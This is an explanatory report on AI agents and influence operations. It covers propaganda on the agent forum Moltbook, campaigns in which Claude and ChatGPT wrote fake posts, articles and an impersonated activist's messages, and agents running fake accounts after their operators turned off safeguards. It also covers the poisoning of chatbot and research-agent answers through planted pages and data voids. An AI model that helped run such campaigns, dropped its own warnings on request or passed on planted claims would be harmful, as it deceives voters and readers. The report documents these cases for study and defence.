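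False beliefs also affected later advice. When the researchers asked the honest agents to recommend three items from the relevant category, 13 to 76 per cent of their answers included the invented item, depending on the model and on whether it searched again.

### Propaganda on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in January 2026, and people are only supposed to watch the agents there. Jose and colleagues classified 673,127 posts and found that political propaganda made up 1 per cent of them, but 42 per cent of the political posts.

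Of nearly 94,000 agents, only 1,402 posted any political propaganda, and 50 of those wrote about half of it. Five communities contained 70 per cent of the propaganda, but most of that was in the general forum, which had 56 per cent of the propaganda but also 62 per cent of all posts. Propaganda made up a much larger share of posts in some small political communities, including 82 per cent in one called "26elections".

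Most agents that repeatedly posted political propaganda did not simply repeat themselves. Of the 347 that posted it at least twice in a single community, 71 mostly reused very similar text. Of the 239 that posted it in several communities, 17 reused similar text across them.

Other agents showed little sign of adopting the message. Posts containing political propaganda received about eight comments on average, compared with seven for ordinary posts, and 69 per cent of those comments were neither political nor propaganda. Another 6.6 per cent were political propaganda, about three times the rate under ordinary posts. However, the classification did not measure agreement, so a comment such as "Great point" would probably count as neutral. Nobody tested whether agents that read the posts changed their stance.

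Sustained conversation was rare. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents through the site's first month and found that 66 per cent of posts received no comments, which limits how much visible support a claim can gather. Only 2.9 per cent of the pairs of agents that interacted commented on each other's posts.

### Do upvotes make agents post more?

Feng and colleagues also conclude that agents post more after receiving many upvotes. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share was about 60 per cent for the most popular agents and fell to about 35 per cent for those of medium popularity.

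A share of 35 per cent is not evidence that votes encouraged the agents. If an agent writes three posts and each is equally likely to be its most popular, on average a third of its posts will come after the most popular one, even if votes have no effect. For an agent with seven posts, the site's average, the figure is 43 per cent. Only the most popular agents have shares clearly above what chance would produce, and their early posts may have done well for other reasons, such as having longer to collect votes.

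The same study found that after their most upvoted post, 71 per cent of agents wrote posts that matched their declared personas less closely. But agents drifted from their personas over time anyway. A craze for trading tokens also produced 57 per cent of the site's posts, most of them in a fixed computer format, and an agent that joined in would have drifted from its persona with or without upvotes. To test whether upvotes cause drift, a study would need to assign votes at random, as Muchnik and colleagues did with human readers. Usman and Williamson did not do this in their peer-voting simulation.

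### Who was really posting?

Any finding about agents on Moltbook depends on the agents having written the posts without much human direction. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) argues that people drove much of the activity, including most of the episodes that made the site famous, such as agents founding a religion and issuing manifestos against humanity. Li traced six of these episodes, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

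Li's test uses the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones. The software behind the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, while a person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li measured the gaps between each account's posts and divided their standard deviation by their average, so a low score means regular posting. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5, which Li treats as autonomous, and 54.8 per cent scored above 1, which Li treats as human-influenced.

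The test probably misses many autonomous agents. If an agent wakes every four hours but posts only half the time, at random, it will score about 0.7 and land in the ambiguous group. An agent can also post irregularly because its computer was switched off. As support, Li notes that irregular accounts dominated the first hours after a 44-hour shutdown. But every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand, so the most attentive owners would have come back first in any case.

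The evidence on ownership is harder to dispute. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. Investigators also found a security flaw that let people post as any agent. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in Li's data, often within a second of one another, until the site intervened. The 50 agents that wrote half of the political propaganda could therefore have anywhere from one to 50 owners. Moltbook shows how easily a few owners can fill a forum with apparently separate voices, but it shows much less about what agents do when left alone.

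### What agent networks can tell us about people

These results apply most directly to other systems in which agents share information, such as a team of AI research assistants that read the web and exchange notes. They are a much weaker guide to how a rumour would spread among the residents of Marlow Falls.

One reason is that the agents in most of these experiments were copies of a single model. In the Mandela-effect trials with Qwen3-8B, the average agent accepted 84.4 per cent of claims. If the five honest agents had decided independently, with the same chance of accepting every claim, they would have unanimously accepted about 43 per cent of claims, but they unanimously accepted 81.7 per cent. Part of the gap arose because some claims were easier to believe than others, but the agents also shared the same training and search results, so five of them added little to the judgement of one.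 Neighbours differ more in whom they trust and what they know, for instance because one of them may have worked at the treatment plant.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) examined more than 4 million Moltbook posts and found several patterns familiar from human forums. For example, a small number of posts attract most of the attention, and interest fades with time. Many different processes can produce those patterns, so they don't show that agent and human networks work the same way. The paper also found that, unlike on human forums, upvotes on Moltbook increased more slowly than the size of the discussion.

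According to a Russian news report, Век's *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026), researchers in Zurich and Budapest gave five language models the same choices that people had faced in two earlier experiments. In one, 277 people judged energy policies after learning how many others supported them. In the other, 284 people decided whether to switch to a messaging app that some of their contacts used. The models generally needed fewer examples of other people's choices before they followed. The same behaviour would therefore tend to spread faster in a network made up only of agents than it does among people.

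The researchers then simulated mixed groups on 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers. As the share of agents rose, more of the network adopted the behaviour, and even a fairly small share made a difference. The researchers calculated the spread from answers to set questions and did not observe any real platform. Their simulated people also reacted to an agent's choice as they would to a friend's.

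## How have influence operations used these techniques?

Influence operations have used language models to fake popularity, expertise and agreement, often in the same campaign. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shift opinion or public debate while hiding who is behind it. In most documented cases, people chose the message and a model helped them write, translate or organise it. In a few campaigns that became public in September 2026, agents reportedly opened accounts, posted and coordinated with little supervision, but there is less public evidence for these cases.

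Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which ban customers who misuse their models and publish some of the cases. The longest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers nine influence operations. The operators included governments, state media, marketing firms, party supporters and an exiled opposition movement.

### Likes and views to order

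In 2025, Anthropic described a business that used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts for clients. Anthropic discovered the misuse in March and reported it in April, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1054*. Claude decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore particular posts, depending on the client's political aims. The content resembled state propaganda, but Anthropic had not confirmed a link to any government.

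These decisions require some understanding of the posts. A simple program that liked every post containing a candidate's name would also like attacks on the candidate. A model can distinguish praise from criticism, and even from sarcasm. If someone used such a system to spread the rumour about lead in Marlow Falls, its accounts could promote a resident's worried post about a home test kit and ignore one that linked to the town's monthly results.

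A larger system, aimed at Malaysia, was designed to fake popularity more directly. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, and found that the system's operators had used Claude to build software for managing about 1,000 fake accounts on X. They loaded census data and millions of voter records into the system to exploit divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The company presented the product as a defence against disinformation and sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

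One setting controlled how many artificial views each target would receive. Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the prime minister's account. The request doesn't show that he knew about it. If the 1,000 fake accounts had supplied all the views, each would have needed to view his posts about 1,000 times. The operators' dashboard showed figures in the millions for a senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify them, and a company that sells views has an incentive to report large numbers.

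### Invented experts and borrowed names

Invented journalists are more convincing when they appear to write for a newspaper. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites posed as independent local newsrooms in different countries and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of made-up journalists.

The operators used Claude to write some of the articles from scratch and to produce others by rewriting genuine news reports. They had it slant the same story in opposite directions for different audiences, or add politics to a story that had none. Rewritten news is harder to dismiss than an invented story because a reader who looks up the event will find that it happened.

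The sites' politics varied, and Anthropic suspects that they depended on who was paying. It thinks at least one client had an interest in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. It describes a heavy focus on Congo, but the 318 articles it counted about the country make up less than 4 per cent of the total. Better evidence of a client's interest is that on 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of one another.

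Other operators published articles in real publications under the names of invented authors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes Dr Manuel Godsin, whose name appeared on 53 articles online, many on African news sites. According to his biography, he had a doctorate from the University of Bergen and worked at the "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". OpenAI found no trace of him in Norway's national research database or the university library. His photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, generated some of the operation's articles, which generally praised Russia and criticised Ukraine and the West.

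Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that an Iranian operation invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under the seven names in about a dozen publications. An author's credentials may matter more to editors than to readers, who see the article in a publication they already know. Experiments that show readers an invented endorsement don't measure the effect on editors.

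Influence operations can also invent an institution to appear authoritative. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examined the International Burke Institute, which described itself as an "expert community" based in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the institute's website linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One, about migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. The site also published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia, and the copied articles were probably meant to make it look respectable.

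Fortune (2026) contacted one of the experts listed on the institute's site, who had not known that it was using her name, and found that others on the list had died before the institute existed. The institute rejected the suggestion that it was not a legitimate think tank. OpenAI linked the institute's promotion to ChatGPT users in Russia, but could not establish how those users were connected to a few people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute at conferences and submitted articles for it.

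Borrowing the name of a trusted institution is quicker than building trust in an invented one. During the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, operators whom Anthropic linked to Iran's Bina Cultural Observatory, a state-aligned propaganda body, attributed false claims to American research institutes, including the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Brookings and RAND. This gives a claim immediate credibility, but makes it easier to refute than a claim attributed to an invented institute, because a real institute can say that it never published the work.

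Anthropic also describes an anti-Muslim Brotherhood campaign that it linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator copied a Swiss organisation's identity and published human-rights reports under it. The operator also used the name of a real Sudanese human-rights group and had Claude write testimony for two people to give at the United Nations Human Rights Council, so that material serving one side of Sudan's war would seem to come from independent witnesses. Anthropic mentions testimony delivered in a live session in its summary of trends, but doesn't confirm in its account of the case that the testimony reached its intended audience.

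Some audiences trust a friend more than an institute. Anthropic linked another operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then use his style in live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved. The operators also sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 of the contacts at once.

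Operators can also make a claim seem more credible by removing signs of doubt. In one case linked to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to delete the warnings and present everything as confirmed. Readers therefore never learned that the model had found no support for those claims.

### Crowds and echoes

After a fake outlet publishes a claim, fake readers can make it look as though people agree with it. The operators of the 70 news sites gave each site an account on X and created more than 250 other accounts to comment on the articles. They created most of the commenting accounts in June and July 2025, around the time the sites appeared. A reader could see what looked like a newspaper, a named reporter and a public discussion, all created by the same operator.

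OpenAI found a similar arrangement in Argentina, where police had arrested Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom news reports describe as an alleged cult leader. ChatGPT users in several countries, including Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, produced articles defending him for Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. They then generated comments that a range of accounts posted on those articles. One set of instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day.

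Some of the accounts complained about *Rolling Stone*'s coverage of Rudnev in comments under the magazine's posts about music. A few of these comments cited an article that seemed to refute the coverage. A member of the operation had edited that article with ChatGPT the day before it appeared, so the operation had helped produce both the comments and the evidence they cited.

In Kenya, Anthropic found one user producing political posts in batches of exactly 50. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The user supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, and told Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous comments by ordinary people. The same template, word for word, had also been used to advertise retail brands. Anthropic found no evidence that the government was involved.

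A crowd of fake accounts can mislead people even when its claims are true. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese operators who posed as Americans from various backgrounds and blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. Some of their posts linked to genuine news stories about power prices. Fact-checking the stories would not reveal that the people posting them were fictitious. Many real Americans share the complaint, and exposing the accounts doesn't refute it. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this debate, which is a reason to separate its evidence about the accounts from its broader claims about the threat to American AI.

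The same operators also invented an audience to influence a real speaker. They posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and investors, and wrote messages to a YouTuber encouraging a former Chinese police officer to talk about the failures of American policy. If this had worked, the criticism would have come from a real person with relevant experience, who might have believed his viewers had asked for it.

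News outlets can also create a false consensus by repeating one another. Anthropic found that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state media outlet, had used Claude to turn Moldovan news, polls and social media posts into articles in Russian. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency. A network of Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated them, which made it look as if several newsrooms had independently confirmed the same story. The material included fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of September 2025.

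Checking a second outlet doesn't help verify a story if that outlet copied the first. Removing the original source's name makes the copying harder to notice. The Malaysian platform's fake news site did this with articles from Russian and Chinese state media, presenting them as independent Malaysian reporting.

An operator can also make agreement look wider by silencing people who disagree. A ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement described campaigns that smeared and harassed government critics and filed false complaints to get their accounts removed. OpenAI found online activity that closely matched some of these claims but could not confirm all of them. A single dissenter greatly reduced conformity in Asch's experiments, so removing a few prominent critics might strengthen an apparent consensus more than adding many fake supporters. No study has tested this on a real platform.

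### From automated posting to autonomous campaigns

Much of this work can be automated without an agent making any decisions. In Bangladesh, a supporter of the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, wrote a program called "fake_news_3.py" that prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts on each run. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which corresponds to about 100 runs. The stories became videos aimed at rural viewers with limited literacy, and another program scheduled the uploads to YouTube. The operator said that "no one knows the news is fake." The system could publish for weeks with little attention from the operator, but it followed the same steps however viewers reacted.

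The operation linked to the exiled Iranian group delegated more to the model. Its members shared an agent whose long-term memory files contained political doctrine, approved sources and rules about wording, so it could keep producing suitable material without a person directing each session. A committee still approved content, and staff passed their corrections up to managers.

The strongest claims about autonomy come from journalism. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, *New York Times*, 2026) reports that Iran, China and groups in Israel set up hundreds of agents using freely available Chinese models. According to American officials and security researchers, the agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts and coordinated their messages. In most cases, the operators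 had turned off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse.

*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a longer reprint of the article, calls the campaigns crude. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and spread memes and criticism of the Republican Party. Nearly 80,000 accounts followed them in the first half of 2026. That count doesn't measure persuasion, and some of the followers may have been fake.

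In the most detailed case, it is unclear how autonomous the agents were. An American official told the *Times* that agents run by IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, had created thousands of accounts and used them to discuss Israel's coming election, with comments both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu. According to *NYT*, the Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, the company's co-founder said that it had bought 10,000 existing accounts and given them to agents, that only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents had little success in boosting engagement with their comments. If so, the agents did not create the accounts they ran.

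The co-founder also denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and described the work as defensive research into how people could misuse weak models. Posting on both sides is consistent with a test, but also with an attempt to inflame an argument or to build accounts that different clients could use later. Even if it was a test, the real users who encountered the agents had not agreed to take part in research.

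Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has provided some independent support for the wider trend. In August 2026, it reported that AI was "embedded within automated systems" that could produce, adapt and distribute content with little human involvement. It mentioned Iranian and Israeli campaigns but gave no details.

Two Six Technologies, a contractor that tracks foreign influence on X, found no comparable change there. Over three years, the number of fake accounts it attributed to each of China and Russia stayed between 5,000 and 11,000. Operators seemed to be reusing old accounts rather than having agents open new ones, perhaps because they lacked the skill or X blocked such attempts. This is consistent with the *Times*, which described a few new campaigns across several platforms, and suggests that such campaigns were still rare, at least on X, although nobody can count fake accounts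 that look entirely genuine.

### What people still did

People did a lot of the work in the cases from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the table, the division of labour between people and models is clearest where investigators could read the operators' prompts. The last row relies on what officials and researchers told the *Times*.

| Operation | What the model did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Turned talking points into batches of 50 posts | Chose the message and hashtags |
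| Russian state media | Wrote articles, captions and broadcast scripts | Chose the material, edited it and put it out |
| "Dr Manuel Godsin" | Wrote articles and social media posts | A manager edited drafts and gave feedback |
| International Burke Institute | Wrote posts and replies promoting the website, and made logos | Assembled the copied articles and false attributions |
| Exiled Iranian opposition | Wrote posts and impersonated an activist | A committee approved content |
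| Chinese "cyber special operations" | Edited progress reports and refused to plan a campaign | Hundreds of staff ran the campaigns |
| Iranian and Chinese agent campaigns | Reportedly opened accounts, posted and coordinated | Set up the agents and turned off safeguards |

The Chinese case best shows the scale of human involvement. According to reports that the user asked ChatGPT to edit, 300 people in one province worked on influence operations, and other provinces had similar teams. The user also described teams experimenting with Chinese models on their own computers, so the teams seem to have used AI to supplement a large workforce rather than replace it.

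The user had also asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the operators went ahead anyway. About two weeks later, the user returned with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, and OpenAI found memes and hashtags online that matched it.

Operators often used AI for office work instead of propaganda. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic had Claude write a radio station's employment contracts, which required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. It also had Claude draw up criteria for scoring the staff's articles and recommend which employees to keep or dismiss.

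In another Russian case, in Latin America, the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for an unknown superior, but also to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operation presented itself publicly as the "Social Research Center", which published genuine research by local employees. The evidence suggests that these employees did not know they were working for Russians. They gave the centre a credibility that would be hard to generate with a model, because they were real researchers who could answer questions honestly about their work.

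Influence operations can cost far more than producing their text. In February 2026, OpenAI described proposals by a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, for campaigns in Africa. The most ambitious had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, and one proposal included recruiting local agents and organising large events. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried out the activities on the ground.

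OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which covers the Latin American research centre and the seven Iranian journalists, concludes that both operations closely resembled complex ones from before modern AI. The models made parts of the work easier, but the basic methods of recruiting staff, inventing authors and approaching editors stayed the same.

### What the investigators could see

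An AI lab can see an operator's requests before anyone posts the results. Those requests often reveal who wrote a message and why, which readers and social media companies can't tell from the message itself. Some of the Iranian operators named their institutions and job titles in conversations with Claude. But Anthropic acknowledges that it can't directly observe an operation once it goes live, and then depends on public posts and on information from other companies and researchers.

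OpenAI could sometimes trace text from a prompt to a public post. In the Rybar case, one prompt produced seven tweets, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. They could not tell how the text had reached those accounts from the ChatGPT user. An operator's description of work done elsewhere is even weaker evidence, because staff writing progress reports have an incentive to impress their superiors.

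One laboratory may also see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked the influence business that Anthropic had exposed earlier that year to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had banned in 2024. Neither company could have made that connection from its own records. Anthropic discovered the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI, and OpenAI began investigating "Dr Godsin" after a lead from Meta.

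The published cases are a poor guide to how common each technique is. Laboratories can report only the misuse they detect, and they have no record of operators who run freely available models on private hardware. Anthropic also says that it chose notable and novel examples rather than typical ones. These gaps matter most when estimating how many operations are autonomous. Someone who wants hundreds of unsupervised agents to open fake accounts has a strong reason to avoid a company that monitors its customers, so laboratories' reports would contain mostly human-run operations even if autonomous ones were becoming common. Press reports may have the opposite bias, because a campaign run by agents is more newsworthy than one run by people.

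## How do planted sources reach people through AI answers?

A chatbot that searches the web can pass on a claim from a page that almost nobody reads. Chatbots now reject most false claims that reliable outlets have covered, but they repeat false claims much more often on subjects where reliable pages are scarce. Audits since 2025 have found chatbots repeating false claims in 5 to about 70 per cent of answers. Much of that range comes from differences in how the auditors chose their questions and what they counted as repeating a claim.

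### From a web page to an answer

Suppose someone invents a "Marlow Falls Water Institute", gives it a website and publishes a page headed "Is there lead in Marlow Falls tap water?" that answers yes and quotes Dr Varga. A resident then asks a chatbot the same question. The chatbot sends the question, or several variations on it, to a search tool, which returns a short list of pages. Software copies passages from those pages into the model's prompt, and the model uses them to write an answer, usually with links.

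| Stage | What remains | What has dropped out of view |
|---|---|---|
| The page | A report with a title, an expert and footnotes | Nothing yet, since a visitor can see that the site is a month old and names no staff |
| The search result | The passages that best match the question | The footer, the "about" page and the site's tiny audience |
| The answer | "Testing has found unsafe levels of lead", with a link | That the claim rests on one unknown organisation |

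The resident could follow the link, but many people don't. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that 60 per cent of searches end without a click. A linked source may also fail to support the sentence it accompanies. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites research on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, which found that about one in nine of their factual claims had no support in the cited sources.

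A planted page can also end up in a model's training data, but there it has no effect until a developer trains a new model. Miller points out in *AI Manipulation* that a page planted for search tools works immediately, without changing the model. Miller counts more than 50 companies that sell "generative engine optimisation", which means getting content into AI answers. Their customers are usually brands.

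The method works best in a data void, a subject on which a search finds little reliable information. Thousands of pages explain how lead gets into drinking water, so a false page on that subject has to compete with all of them. Only the town's website covers the water in Marlow Falls, and its monthly results may be a table of figures with no mention of the rumour. The planted page has the resident's question as its title, so the search tool may well rank it first. Models tend to accept claims from sources that look expert, and here the model would find nothing that openly contradicts the planted page.

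AI answers can depend on very few pages, even on popular subjects. According to Indicator's *How to poison AI research agents*, researchers at Cornell Tech found that agents built for in-depth research often relied on a handful of Reddit and Wikipedia pages for an entire topic, no matter how the user phrased the question. The researchers added a few words to one such page and got agents to recommend products that don't exist.

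### An invented think tank

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy looks like an American think tank, but a small notice at the bottom of its website states that Piro, an American firm, created it on behalf of the Israeli Government Advertising Agency. Piro has received $900,000 from the Israeli government. The site has a red, white and blue colour scheme, and its reports have footnotes and tables of contents. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) found that the institute had published more than 100 reports in just over a week, since 6 August 2026, and that none had a named author.

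Many of the reports start from a question that someone might type into a chatbot, such as "What is the Current Situation in the Gaza Strip?" The institute describes the research it cites as peer-reviewed and academic, but it often cites the Israeli army and foreign ministry. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 of the reports through detection software, which flagged all of them as written by AI, though such software makes mistakes.

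The reports do not simply repeat the Israeli government's positions. According to one, there is only weak evidence that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents, a theory Israel's prime minister has promoted. Another, the Hanover Institute's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026), describes putting 20 questions about an antisemitic conspiracy theory to ChatGPT, which refuted it every time. A reader who checked that report might find nothing false in it, but the more general problem is that a government paid for what looks like independent research.

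Piro disclosed this by filing the reports with the US Justice Department, as American law requires of agents for foreign governments, and in a notice on the website that names both the firm and its client. But the notice is at the foot of the page. If a chatbot quoted a paragraph from the middle and attributed it to "the Hanover Institute", the user would see a plausible name but not the sponsor.

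On its "about" page, the institute defends leaving out authors' names by arguing that "a finding should stand or fall on its sources" and that the subject attracts harassment (Gault, 2026, *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*). Both are reasonable grounds for withholding a name, but neither explains why the sponsor appears only in small print. Piro did not reply to Gault, but its co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told Politico that the firm's work was to "put accurate, sourced facts into the public record" and counter misinformation about Israel.

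The evidence that the site targets chatbots is strong but indirect. Piro's agreement with its client, as filed with the Justice Department, doesn't mention AI, but the firm advertises a service called "AI Story Optimization". The institute's website also includes a file designed to make the site easier for language models to read.

It is unclear whether this has worked. Responsible Statecraft did not report any chatbot citing the institute. It did report that chatbots had cited a separate group of pro-Israel websites, often without identifying them as part of an Israeli campaign. Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager, created those websites under a $46.5 million contract.

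One of the institute's articles argues that the number of organisations accusing Israel of restricting food to Gaza adds little weight to the accusation, because each reached its conclusion by the same route. Whether this is true depends, as with the five warnings about lead in Marlow Falls, on whether the organisations gathered their evidence independently. The argument applies more clearly to the institute, since a chatbot that cited five of its reports would be relying on a single contractor.

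### A fake video, repeated within a day

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X in which a man claiming to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, falsely accused him of misconduct. It drew more than 850,000 views in a day before X suspended the account. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US government's centre on foreign influence, writes that independent researchers linked the video to Storm-1516. This Russian group had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, in 2024.

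The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of such misconduct. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. An accurate answer would have been that someone had made the accusation in a video that was probably fake. AI Overview's citations did not mention the accusation, so a voter who followed them would have found no support for the claim and no sign of its source. Google and Microsoft did not respond to NewsGuard's request for comment.

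These answers almost certainly came from searching the web, because the accusation was too recent for the models' training data. It was also an extreme case of a data void, because for the first few hours nearly everything online about it came from people spreading it. On 21 October, the same day as NewsGuard's test, Lead Stories published *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), a fact-check in which the real man said he was not the person in the video.

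Publishing a fact-check doesn't always stop AI models from giving misinformation. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave it misinformation about false claims both before and after it published articles on those claims.

Brandt argues that the accusation carried more authority as a chatbot's answer than as a post. She also notes that Storm-1516 may have benefited from chatbots without targeting them. Nobody knows how many voters saw the chatbots' answers, and the video had already reached a large audience.

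### The dispute over the Pravda network

Researchers disagree about how far Russia's deliberate attempts to influence chatbots have succeeded. Most of the argument concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites (about 150 in early 2025) that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the network was probably aimed at AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

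NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Moscow-based network had spread. For each claim, it used a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 per cent repeated the claim, 48.22 per cent debunked it, and the rest gave no real answer.

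Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a very different figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025). They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok several times each, from Manchester and Bern. Only 21 of 416 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site.

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for a ban that never happened. Alyukov and colleagues tested the same claim but asked, "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and requested a yes or no. None of their questions assumed that a claim was true or tried to get the chatbot to write misinformation. NewsGuard also counted answers that repeated a claim while urging caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only those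 that confirmed it.

Chatbots sometimes repeated false claims even when the question was worded neutrally. When NewsGuard asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots answered that they had. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its audit. By then, chatbots could find NewsGuard's own article online, which may have helped make up for a lack of reliable sources.

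Neither audit shows that the Pravda network caused most of the false answers. In NewsGuard's test, about 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers linked to a Pravda article that made the claim, and some of those 56 debunked it. Two of the chatbots did not cite sources, so more answers could have drawn on Pravda. In the other study, Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot.

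Alyukov and colleagues attribute chatbots' citations of Pravda to data voids rather than grooming. All 34 citations came in answers to obscure questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. They also argue that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda republishes almost everything.

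The first finding is convincing, but the argument about intent is weaker. A network that publishes millions of articles on every subject will fill many voids without looking for them. Riddle, a publication about Russia, likewise argues that the two audits are compatible, because propaganda does best where reliable information is scarce. Leaked plans reported elsewhere give some evidence of intent, though they don't show whether such efforts succeed. International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot* describes a Bloomberg report on a Kremlin-linked group's plans to create 200,000 German web pages aimed at the sources AI tools use.

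### Newer audits

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 recent claims spread by Russia, China or Iran, asking one neutral and one leading question about each. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise of the question "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", which referred to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. NewsGuard found a lower rate of 48 per cent in 2025, but that test included prompts designed to produce misinformation, which the newer one left out.

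NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, which most audits don't do. Chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. AI summaries above the results left them unchallenged more often, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the claims they covered. Chatbots can therefore be better than searching, even though they sometimes repeat propaganda.

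Miller, Perry and Devine tested five models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake Russian human-rights group under American and European sanctions, in *GEO for Geopolitics*, a 2026 report for the think tank Demos. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) that 16.6 per cent of answers endorsed the group's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Some of the models were old or small, and OpenAI said that its model had since been retired and had been available only to developers.

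GDI deliberately tested data voids by asking Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about false or contested claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. Both models repeated the claim in about 70 per cent of answers, including answers that added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20 per cent of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34 per cent.

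| Audit | How it chose its questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | Claims from the Pravda network, with neutral, leading and hostile prompts | 34% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Yes-or-no questions about obscure and well-known claims | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR and NewsGuard, 2026 | Recent claims by three states, with neutral and leading questions | About 25% did not clearly debunk the claim |
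| Miller and colleagues, 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned group | 16.6% endorsed the claim or treated it as legitimate |
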